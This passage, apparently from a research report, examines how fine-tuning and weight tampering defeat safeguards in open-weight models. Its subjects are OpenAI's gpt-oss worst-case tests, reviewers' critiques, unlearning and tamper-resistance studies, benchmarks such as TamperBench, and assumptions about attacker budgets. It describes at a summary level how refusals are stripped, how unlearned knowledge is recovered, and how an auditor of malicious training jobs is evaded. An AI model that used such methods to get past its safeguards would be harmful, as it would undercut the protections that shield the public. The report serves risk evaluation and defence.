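Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's hacking. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, the tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3. OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an entire attack. No model completed any of them unaided. The researchers had no human baseline, but they expected that a security professional could complete all five.

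The steps that had helped in biology did little for hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. The tuned model didn't try to browse the web 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, mishandling tools or abandoning promising approaches. Since gpt-oss had already been trained heavily on long tasks, training on 264 more puzzles was unlikely to fix these weaknesses.

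The researchers tried other ways to raise the scores, including supervised training on a stronger model's successful attempts, and none added more than four points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

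### The argument for release

OpenAI defended releasing gpt-oss on the grounds of both absolute and marginal risk. The tuned model was generally no more capable than o3, which was below High, so OpenAI concluded that the tuned model was below High too. OpenAI also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download, because other open-weight models came close to the tuned model's scores in biology. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model hadn't reached High in either area.

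The researchers compared o3 with a version of gpt-oss tuned for biology. They didn't tune o3 in the same way, but the argument doesn't require it. If o3 is below the threshold without special tuning, and tuned gpt-oss is no better than o3, then tuned gpt-oss is also below the threshold. A higher score from a specially tuned o3 would not change that.

More seriously, nobody outside OpenAI knows how far below High o3 was. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviewed the study's methods, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Tuned gpt-oss also fell short on ProtocolQA and on the new TroubleshootingBench, so the finding that it was below High depends heavily on its weakness at correcting laboratory procedures. That may well be the right skill to focus on, since a novice who can't work out why an experiment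 failed is unlikely to get far. But OpenAI hasn't published the score at which a model would become High, or explained how it chose that score. Being about as good as o3 is reassuring if o3 was well below that score, but if it was close, a few points on one test could reverse the conclusion.

To estimate marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss that could browse the web with rival models that they hadn't tuned and, in most tests, hadn't given a browser. This comparison is cautious because it is biased against gpt-oss, so the true difference between its worst-case version and theirs was probably smaller than the scores suggest.

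But the conclusion also depended on timing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the tuned model generally beat in SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while the work was under way, and adding them to the comparison allowed OpenAI to say that gpt-oss didn't significantly advance what open models could do. If every developer reasons like this, a series of releases could greatly increase the overall danger even if each one seems to add little. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well.

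### Could another attacker do better?

In their November 2026 framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues say that ordinary tests, in which the tester sends prompts and reads answers, can establish only a lower bound on a model's worst behavior. Tests that modify the weights give tighter upper bounds because they show what someone could extract from the model.

Modifying the weights also gives only a lower bound on R(M, B), the worst risk reachable within a budget, because a version that OpenAI didn't find could be more dangerous than the one it tested. To treat the result as an upper bound, an assessor has to assume that no attacker within the budget would search better than OpenAI did.

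That's a fair assumption for most attackers, because few groups have a comparable training system or OpenAI's experience with it. The researchers also had internal data, some of which a novice would lack the expertise to assemble. They didn't expect further training to produce dramatic gains, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement training.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short of the worst case. Their training sets were fairly small and left out important skills. For example, the cybersecurity data included many cryptography puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. The tuned models used simple tools, although other researchers had improved results by dividing an attack among several cooperating agents. The team also did not try further pre-training, which could have restored the biological information that OpenAI had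 filtered out of the original training data.

The study has some evidence on that last point. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The researchers suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by putting biology text back. But the comparison is evidence about halving ordinary biology data, and much weaker evidence about the hazardous documents that the filter removed altogether.

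It's also unclear how much computation the search used. Wallace and colleagues give the imagined attacker a budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars, but they don't say what OpenAI spent, and the company put off estimating the cost of such an attack. According to the model card, the original training took 2.1 million hours on high-end chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. An attacker at the upper end of the assumed budget could therefore pay for a training run as large as the original. The claim that such an attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch must depend mainly on the data and know-how required, and on the cost of failed experiments.

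Tse and colleagues argue that an assessor of open weights has to consider a distribution of possible modified versions. OpenAI tested a refusal-free version and one specialised version for each of two dangers. Besides fine-tuning a model, people who download it may merge it with other models, compress it, or edit its weights directly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, that testing every attack would take too much computation, and that nobody yet knows which attacks an assessor can safely skip.

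Some of the dangerous versions in that distribution may come from people who mean no harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights, which took far more money and expertise to produce than the attacker has. OpenAI told reviewers that such cases were outside the assessment's scope. Excluding such cases seems hard to justify for a model that businesses can freely adapt.

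### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI consulted METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang while it could still change the tests. They saw a draft of the study, details of the training data, and results from a trial of the method on o4-mini. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers called highly urgent. For instance, it added training data on correcting laboratory procedures and created a new test whose questions weren't online.

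OpenAI turned down three of the urgent recommendations. The first was to have the model generate several answers and pick the best in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this in some of its cybersecurity tests and expected little gain from extending it. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI thought this would leave a major gap. The third was to estimate how well an attacker could do by using a closed model and turning to gpt-oss only when the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. That is true of the tests, but a closed model would be more likely to refuse a real attacker's requests, so the reply doesn't answer the concern.

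METR made 17 of the recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. It thinks OpenAI carried out five of those six but only partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds fixed before testing, but didn't reveal them.

METR says it worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its published review. At OpenAI's request, it removed a comparison between the draft and the published study, though it says it didn't change its conclusions. Recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days. The review is good evidence that OpenAI improved its tests in response to criticism, but it isn't an endorsement of the release, because METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

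### How the comparison has aged

Open-weight models have improved so much since August 2025 that the developer of a leading one could probably no longer use the first part of OpenAI's argument. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.AI in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Both are much more capable than o3. CAISI also estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

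The change is clearest in cybersecurity. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes tested Moonshot AI's new model shortly before its weights were due to be published. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17, on average, of a long simulated attack on a company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes concluded that, with directions and initial access to the network, Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, which used different simulations and so aren't directly comparable, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete even the easy ones.

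A fine-tuning test can also become less decisive as models improve. In 2025 it was useful because the released gpt-oss was below the High threshold and nobody knew whether a fine-tuned version would stay below it. If a model already reaches the threshold once its refusals are removed, further training on biology or hacking may reveal a greater danger but cannot show that the model is safe to publish.

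The marginal-risk part of the argument, however, gets easier to make, because each powerful open-weight release raises the baseline against which the next one is judged.

### Which other developers have published such a test?

At least one other developer, the American company Thinking Machines, has published the results of a worst-case fine-tuning test. It tested Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it released in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran those versions through its tests on weapons and hacking. The company found no danger beyond that of existing open-weight models.

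The company calls this a study to elicit worst-case capabilities, but the training it describes only removed refusals. OpenAI also trained for biology and hacking. Removing refusals alone can leave other abilities hidden, as the UK AI Security Institute's experiments showed. The post also gives conclusions without scores, so readers can't tell how close the models came to the others in the comparison.

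Thinking Machines defends the release mainly on marginal risk. It argues that people could already download models at least as capable in the dangerous areas, and that defenders were already dealing with those models. But it doesn't treat this as sufficient by itself. It also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangers easier to exploit, for example because it handles images and sound or because users can customise it easily. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, and one, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous capability in weapons and hacking.

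*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* names gpt-oss as the only known case, but it predates Inkling. If it was right at the time, no major Chinese developer and no European developer had published anything similar. But its 22 authors didn't claim to have audited every model's documentation, and their statement doesn't establish what developers did for the mid-2026 releases. A company may also have run such tests without publishing them.

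Z.AI helped to write the November 2026 framework, which says developers should treat testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before releasing weights. The framework sorts models into three zones. A model is in the green zone, and suitable for full release, only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and modified versions of it, including maliciously tuned ones. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues add that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open weights than for a hosted model, and that developers should report this uncertainty.

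The framework presents Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, from August 2026, as an example of staged release. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework calls for evaluating a maliciously tuned version, but it is unclear from the description whether Z.AI's evaluations included one.

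Government testers have examined several Chinese models, but mostly as released. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards didn't stop it from helping develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. UK AISI tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Decoder reports that the institute didn't tune the models and warned that the scores might slightly understate their best performance.

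Other groups have studied modified models after release. The Combating Terrorism Center tested "abliterated" models, whose refusals others had already removed by editing the weights, and found almost no guardrails left. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, Yong and colleagues stripped the safeguards from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in 2026 with about $500 of fine-tuning, and the model seemed to keep nearly all its ability. Moonshot could have run the same experiment before publishing the weights, when it could still have kept them private.

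## How can ease of fine-tuning toward danger be measured?

When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss, they measured what the model could do after one large, undisclosed amount of fine-tuning. That left open whether an attacker with a hundredth of the resources could have made the model almost as capable. To find out, a tester has to fine-tune a model at several budgets and measure how quickly its score on a dangerous task rises as the budget grows.

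### The curve c(B)

One measure is c(B), the highest score on a chosen test of dangerous capability that someone can get a model to reach by fine-tuning it within budget B. The released model's score is c(0). Like R(M, B), c(B) never falls as the budget grows. It is easier to measure than R(M, B) because it covers only what the model can do, not who might misuse it or how much harm would follow.

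To plot c(B) as a single line, a tester has to either convert every part of the budget, such as data and skill, into one unit, or vary one part and hold the rest fixed. Researchers usually count training steps, or updates of the weights. Dollars would be more useful for deciding whether to release a model, because they can include the cost of data and expertise.

Three numbers can summarise the curve. The gap, c(B) − c(0), is how much a given budget adds to the released model's score. The slope is how much the score rises per extra dollar over some range of budgets, and a model's fine-tunability is this slope. The threshold cost, B\*, is the smallest budget at which the score reaches the level τ that marks a capability threshold:

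B\* = min { B : c(B) ≥ τ }

Suppose models X and Y both score 20% at release, and the capability threshold corresponds to a score of 60%. The table uses invented numbers.

| Fine-tuning budget | c(B) for model X | c(B) for model Y |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | 20% |
| $100 | 60% | 21% |
| $1,000 | 64% | 27% |
| $10,000 | 67% | 45% |
| $50,000 | 68% | 60% |
| $100,000 | 69% | 72% |

Testing X and Y as released would not reveal any difference between them. But if each model first reaches 60% at the budget shown, B\* is $100 for X and $50,000 for Y, so far more people could afford to make X dangerous than Y.

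The gap gives the opposite ranking. With $100,000 to spend, an attacker gains 49 points on X and 52 on Y, so Y looks slightly worse. The slope depends on where the tester measures it. Over the first $100, X gains 40 points and Y gains one, but between $10,000 and $50,000, X gains one point and Y gains 15. Even B\* depends on the choice of threshold. With a 70% threshold, Y would cross it between $50,000 and $100,000, and X wouldn't cross it at any budget in the table. B\* is probably the most useful of these numbers for a decision about release, but only if the threshold is set at the right level.

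The gap also combines the effect of removing refusals with the effect of raising ability. If h is the score of a helpful-only version, then

c(B) − c(0) = [h − c(0)] + [c(B) − h]

The difference h − c(0) comes from removing refusals, and c(B) − h comes from bringing out hidden ability or adding new ability. A tester who doesn't measure h can't tell how much of the total gap, c(B) − c(0), comes from removing refusals.

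### What a test can prove

As with R(M, B), a test gives only a lower bound on c(B). If ĉ(B) is the best score among the versions the tester made, then ĉ(B) ≤ c(B). Testers can therefore overestimate B\* but can't underestimate it. If a tester reaches the threshold for $500, an attacker can too, so B\* is at most $500. If the tester spends $500 and fails, B\* could still be $50, because somebody else may know a better method.

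That is true of a model's real scores, but measured scores also include luck. Suppose a tester makes 40 versions of a model and reports the highest score on a test of 100 questions. The top-scoring version probably got a few answers right by luck, so the reported score may exceed c(B). Retesting that version on new questions removes most of this error.

Testers and attackers may also pay different amounts for the same result. If a tester trains 40 versions to find one that works, the tester pays for all 40, but an attacker who copies the successful settings from a published paper pays for only one training run.

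### How the gap grows with model size

FAR.AI used *The Safety Gap Toolkit* to compare models of different sizes before and after removing their safeguards. The researchers calculated each model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying the share of openly dangerous questions it answered rather than refused by its accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects. They called the rise in this product after safeguard removal the "safety gap". The most direct test would request real instructions for building weapons and have experts check the answers, but the researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could be dangerous.

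The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Accuracy on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and fine-tuning hardly changed it. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, while models without safeguards answered up to 95%. If all the models without safeguards had answered 95%, their effective dangerous capability, which is accuracy multiplied by the share of dangerous questions answered, would have been 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52 for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81 for the largest. Most of the original models scored below 0.05, so testing only those would not have shown that effective dangerous capability rises with size. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models showed the same pattern.

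This product is a rough measure. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that answered every question by guessing would score about 0.25. The calculation also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, and the researchers acknowledge that this may overstate the danger. Fine-tuning lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, a loss that didn't show up in the multiple-choice scores.

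The toolkit measures c(0) and one other point on the curve, at a very small budget. Since accuracy hardly changed, nearly all of the gap came from removing refusals. The study shows that larger models have more dangerous knowledge for an attacker to unlock, but not how much more an attacker could teach them.

### Undoing unlearning

A developer can try to raise B\* through unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge as well as to refuse. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the lost biology knowledge with 11 attacks, five that searched for effective prompts and six that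 tampered with the model's weights or internal activity.

The table gives the accuracy of the original model and the best version from four of the methods on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%. The last column gives a general measure of how well each model converses before any attack.

| Model | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score, out of 10 |
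|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Unlearning lowered c(0) to about the level of guessing but hardly raised B\*. None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. Only TAR resisted the attacks, but its model could barely write fluent sentences, so few people would have wanted to use it.

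Che and colleagues also proposed using fine-tuning to estimate the danger from prompts that users will discover after a hosted model is released, which its developer can't test in advance. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried prompt attacks that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. So a short fine-tuning test can give a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might draw out, even for a model that no outsider can fine-tune.

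The five exceptions show that the estimate can fail. The 65 models are also weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be, because all of them derive from the same original and most are successive versions from eight training runs.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Fine-tuning can't restore knowledge that a model never had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the main training text. The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when they couldn't compare the answer options, with no apparent loss of ability in other subjects.

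The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 documents about the missing subjects, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, whereas attackers had overcome earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

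Each 10,000-step attack took only 17 hours on two high-end chips. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for very little. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200 and uses this as a rough figure for the cost of defeating the safeguard. B\* could be higher than $200, because the attacks didn't fully succeed and continuing them would cost more, or lower, because a better attack might cost less.

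Good data may be harder to get than computation. "The WMDP Benchmark" reports that its datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and information that would help to build a weapon could be harder to collect. If each attacker had to assemble such a dataset, B\* would consist mostly of the cost of data, and the number of training steps would be a poor measure of it. Once somebody published a suitable dataset, B\* would fall to roughly the price of the computation.

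A filtered model can also use information that it didn't learn in training. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A tester who gives the model a search tool may therefore measure a much higher c(B) than one who doesn't. The higher score may not mean much more danger, though, because someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model.

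Any estimate of B\* also needs a date. The forum post cites Epoch AI's estimates that hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.4 times a year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. Over three years, costs would fall by a factor of 1.4³ ≈ 2.7 with better hardware alone, or (1.4 × 3)³ ≈ 74 with both. To keep B\* above $10,000 for three years, a developer would need a safeguard that costs about $27,000 to defeat today in the first case, or $740,000 in the second. The higher figure seems doubtful, because the threefold gain is for training a new model from scratch, and someone fine-tuning a published model may not benefit as much.

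B\* may be higher for larger models, but the post's writer knew of no published measurements of how resistance changes with size. Suppose B\* is proportional to Nᵏ, where N is the number of weights, and equals $200 for 7 billion weights. Then k would have to be about 1.07 for B\* to reach $27,000 at 700 billion weights, and about 1.8 for it to reach $740,000. If every model needed the same number of steps, k would be about 1, because the cost of a step is roughly proportional to size. But larger models tend to learn more from each example, which would make k smaller.

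### How small changes reverse a result

TAR had seemed much stronger when its developers tested it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024), which introduced TAR, reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) re-examined TAR and another defense, RepNoise, using models that each defense's developers had released.

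They repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. In the new runs, all three attacks raised the model's score on WMDP biology above 60% at least once, close to its score before unlearning. RepNoise also failed at two of the training settings its developers had used, where the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as one without the defense.

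Random variation like this helps attackers, who can keep the best result and discard the rest. If an attack costs $100 per attempt and works one time in five, an attacker who keeps trying will spend $500 on average to succeed. The average score over many runs would make the defense look strong, even though it only raises the attacker's expected cost from $100 to $500.

Other small changes mattered. The attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues used a standard training program instead of the developers' own. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the original format, but over 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. They hadn't fine-tuned it, so the original test had underestimated even c(0).

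Tamirisa and colleagues reported the average over 28 attacks, which also made TAR look stronger. Twenty of the attacks were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. The two that used LoRA largely broke the defense but counted for only a fourteenth of the average. Since an attacker would choose the method that works, the highest score is a better estimate of c(B) than the average.

Qi and colleagues even recovered much of TAR's supposedly unlearned biology by fine-tuning the model on data its developers had picked for it to remember. That data shouldn't have contained any of the unlearned biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on unrelated data is therefore a useful check on any claim of unlearning, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* passed it.

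Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims, as the makers of burglary-resistant safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A model developer could likewise state which methods the testers used, how much they spent, how many times they tried and what their best result was. The developer would then be describing ĉ(B) honestly, without promising anything about untried attacks.

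### Benchmarks that search harder

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to make such searches systematic. It cites a review which found that developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defenses last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. *TamperBench* tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 combinations of settings for each pairing. It reports the most harmful version that keeps at least 90% of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

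Without the limit on lost ability, the search could select a version of Qwen3-8B that complied with harmful requests but whose score on the general test had fallen from 59% to 18%. Even with the limit, all 21 models reached at least 0.74 out of 1 on StrongREJECT, the measure of harmful compliance that FAR.AI also used in its attacks on closed models.

Hossain and colleagues also compared a strong attack with a weakened one, limited to 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. The weak attack raised an undefended Qwen3-8B to 0.56, but only to 0.07 when the model had a defense called Booster that the researchers had tuned against that attack. But neither of the two defenses they tuned kept any model below 0.82 against the strong attack. So a defense can flatten the start of the curve and do almost nothing further along. Such a defense may help customers who weaken a model by accident, but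 it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures models during fine-tuning as well as before and after it. Every 100 steps of a 500-step run, it multiplies a model's error rate on dangerous biology questions by its average accuracy on three general tests. It adds up these results over the run to get a tamper resistance integral, which is high when a model keeps failing the dangerous questions and doing well on the general tests. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defense, scored highest of 11 models, at 0.358. TAR scored lowest because it had lost so much general ability.

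Models sometimes got worse and then partly recovered during the run, so a tester who checks only the final version can miss the most dangerous one. But the integral doesn't show when a model crossed a threshold, and models with very different B\* could get the same score. Small differences in the score mean little, since Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions from each test, which gives a standard error of five percentage points at around 50% accuracy. One defended Llama model scored 0.321 and an undefended one 0.316, a difference that is no evidence that the defense helped.

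Both benchmarks focus on fine-tuning, but an attacker may have easier options. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised attack success rates against defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% without fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test of open-weight safeguards. If the easiest way to make a model dangerous involves no training, the model can have a high B\* for fine-tuning and still be poorly protected.

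### Predicting the result in advance

It would be much cheaper to estimate c(B) from short trials than to run every attack in full. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, study how well anyone can predict the outcome of fine-tuning before it finishes. They divide the expected squared error of the best possible prediction into a part that no amount of observation removes and a part V(x) that shrinks as the predictor spends more computation, x, on a trial run. Under certain assumptions about the later stages of training, V(x) eventually shrinks no faster than

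K x^(−α)

where K and α are positive constants that depend on the task and the training method. If V(x) follows this curve and α is 0.5, halving it takes four times as much computation. A tester should stop a trial when further computation would cost more than the improvement in the prediction is worth.

Luo and colleagues sort tasks into three groups. In the first, facts about the model and the data are enough for a good prediction. In the second, the predictor has to observe early training. In the third, random variation outweighs everything else. The experiments with random seeds suggest that attacks on TAR were hard to predict, since the same attack could fail on one run and succeed on the next.

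The theory is meant to help people avoid wasting money on ordinary fine-tuning, and it predicts the result of one chosen dataset and method. c(B) is the best result over all datasets and methods within the budget, so even an accurate prediction for one attack could be far below it. Short trials could still help testers decide which attacks to run in full, and so get closer to c(B) for the same money.

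### What nobody has measured yet

There is no agreed measure of how easily fine-tuning makes a model dangerous. *TamperBench* reports the worst version of a model that a search can find, and *TamperTest* reports an average over a training run, but neither gives B\*, the threshold cost in dollars. Even if testers agreed to report B\*, they would need a risk threshold to compare it with, and according to Tse and colleagues, nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

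Most of the evidence also comes from small models. Che and colleagues used one with 8 billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues used ones with 6.9 billion. Hossain and colleagues ran only preliminary tests above 8 billion, on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, which they found about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones. FAR.AI tested models with up to 405 billion weights, but only for removing refusals. Tse and colleagues argue that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computation and expertise, which would limit it mainly to well-resourced attackers. The $500 attack on Kimi K2.5 suggests that removing refusals can be cheap even on a leading model, but adding abilities might cost far more.

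Added ability is the least studied part of the curve. *TamperBench* measures whether a model complies, and the unlearning studies measure whether an attacker can recover knowledge the model once had. *Deep Ignorance* comes closer, because its filtered models had to learn the material for the first time, but it tested recall of facts, not the ability to carry out a dangerous task. To measure added ability properly, a tester would have to train a helpful-only version on dangerous tasks at several budgets and publish the score at each. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss provide only one such score.

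## How strong an attacker should the assessment assume?

Even if testers measured a model's dangerous ability at every fine-tuning budget, they would still have to decide which budget to assume attackers have. Model Y, the invented model that reaches the 60% threshold when someone spends $50,000 on it, is safe if attackers have $10,000 and dangerous if they have $100,000. Two assessors with identical results could disagree about whether the model is dangerous, without either being wrong about the model, because they disagree about who might attack it. Real results can also reverse when the budget grows. The defense Booster looked effective when Hossain and colleagues attacked it with a small budget, but failed when they used a larger one.

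### What a budget consists of

Money is a convenient way to summarize an attacker's budget, but it can't always make up for a shortage of other resources. Computation is the easiest resource to buy. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of an H100, a high-end chip, at $2.50 to $3 an hour. Data can cost almost nothing or a great deal, depending on the attacker's goal. Ten examples may be enough to remove refusals, but teaching a model hazardous biology takes a specialist collection.

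An attacker's machine-learning skill and domain knowledge are separate resources. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes attackers by their technical ability, their expertise in the subject and the computation they can use. An engineer who knows no biology could train a model on laboratory procedures but couldn't tell whether its answers had improved.

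Time limits how often an attacker can retry after a failure. Murphy and colleagues report that a fine-tuning job took 1.5 to 4 hours on a closed model, while one on an open-weight model took about 15 minutes on H100 chips. The open models were small, so the comparison isn't exact. Someone with a private copy of a model can also run as many attempts as their hardware allows.

An attacker who uses a hosted service faces limits that a bigger budget doesn't remove. The provider screens the data, decides which training methods to offer and caps the size of the dataset. Running several jobs also raises the risk of being caught. Egler and colleagues' auditor caught 56.2% of malicious jobs, so an attacker who needed three jobs would get all of them past it only about 8% of the time (0.438³), if the outcomes were independent. In practice, the attacker's chances are better than that, because a trick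 that gets past the auditor once will often work again.

### Choosing the budget

One approach is to match the attacker in the developer's threat model, its account of who might cause a given harm and how. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy, which refers to "realistic attackers". Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for, their result is a reasonable upper bound on what those attackers could achieve. For example, a hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model.

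Nobody has a reliable list of potential attackers, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to assume weak ones. Attackers also share their work, so a novice can download a version that an expert has already tuned. For an open-weight model, the assessment should therefore assume the skill and resources of the most capable person willing to publish the result, even if the main concern is misuse by novices.

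A stricter rule is to assume the best-resourced actor who could obtain the weights. For an open-weight model, that could be anyone in the world, and for a closed model, it is whoever could steal the weights. Taken literally, the rule means assuming a state that could train a dangerous model of its own. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had millions of dollars but couldn't build gpt-oss from scratch. That is a more sensible ceiling, because anyone more capable doesn't need the model. It does leave out a state that could build its own model but would save time by fine-tuning somebody else's.

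A developer could instead set the computation for test fine-tuning at a fixed share of the original training computation, perhaps 1%, since Davidson and colleagues found that useful fine-tuning typically took less than that. The developer could commit to the figure before testing, and an auditor could check it against the computing logs. But an attacker's wealth has nothing to do with how much computation the original training used. For gpt-oss, 1% is 21,000 chip-hours, or $42,000 at $2 an hour. For GPT-4, it is about $500,000. If a developer found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, this rule would also cut the safety test to a tenth, although attackers would have as much money as before.

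Testers can avoid guessing about attackers by trying to raise the model's score until it stops improving. OpenAI partly did this in its cybersecurity tests, where researchers tried several extra methods and none added more than four points. But a score may level off only because the testers have run out of good ideas, or it may level off temporarily. The first $100 spent on model Y raises its score by one point, and testers who stopped there would miss another 51. The final score also doesn't show who could afford to reach it. If it levels off only after $10 million of training, testers learn little about what attackers with $10,000 could do.

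For a hosted model, a realistic attacker seems the best assumption, provided the developer revises the estimate as attackers improve. For open weights, assuming an attacker much weaker than Wallace and colleagues' ceiling would be too generous to the developer, because one expert can equip many novices.

In either case, testers should also publish the scores at lower budgets, so that readers who assume a different attacker can find the relevant score. They should also say whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out.

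### What published attacks have cost

The table lists three kinds of attacker with the costs and sizes researchers have reported. Experts ran all of these experiments, so a novice who repeated one might spend as much and still fail.

| Attacker | Reported costs and sizes | Which figures are estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A lone novice using a hosted service | Ten examples and under $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo; 340 examples and under $245 for GPT-4; about $50 a job for the closed models that Murphy and colleagues attacked | The researchers estimated the $245; the other two are reported fine-tuning costs |
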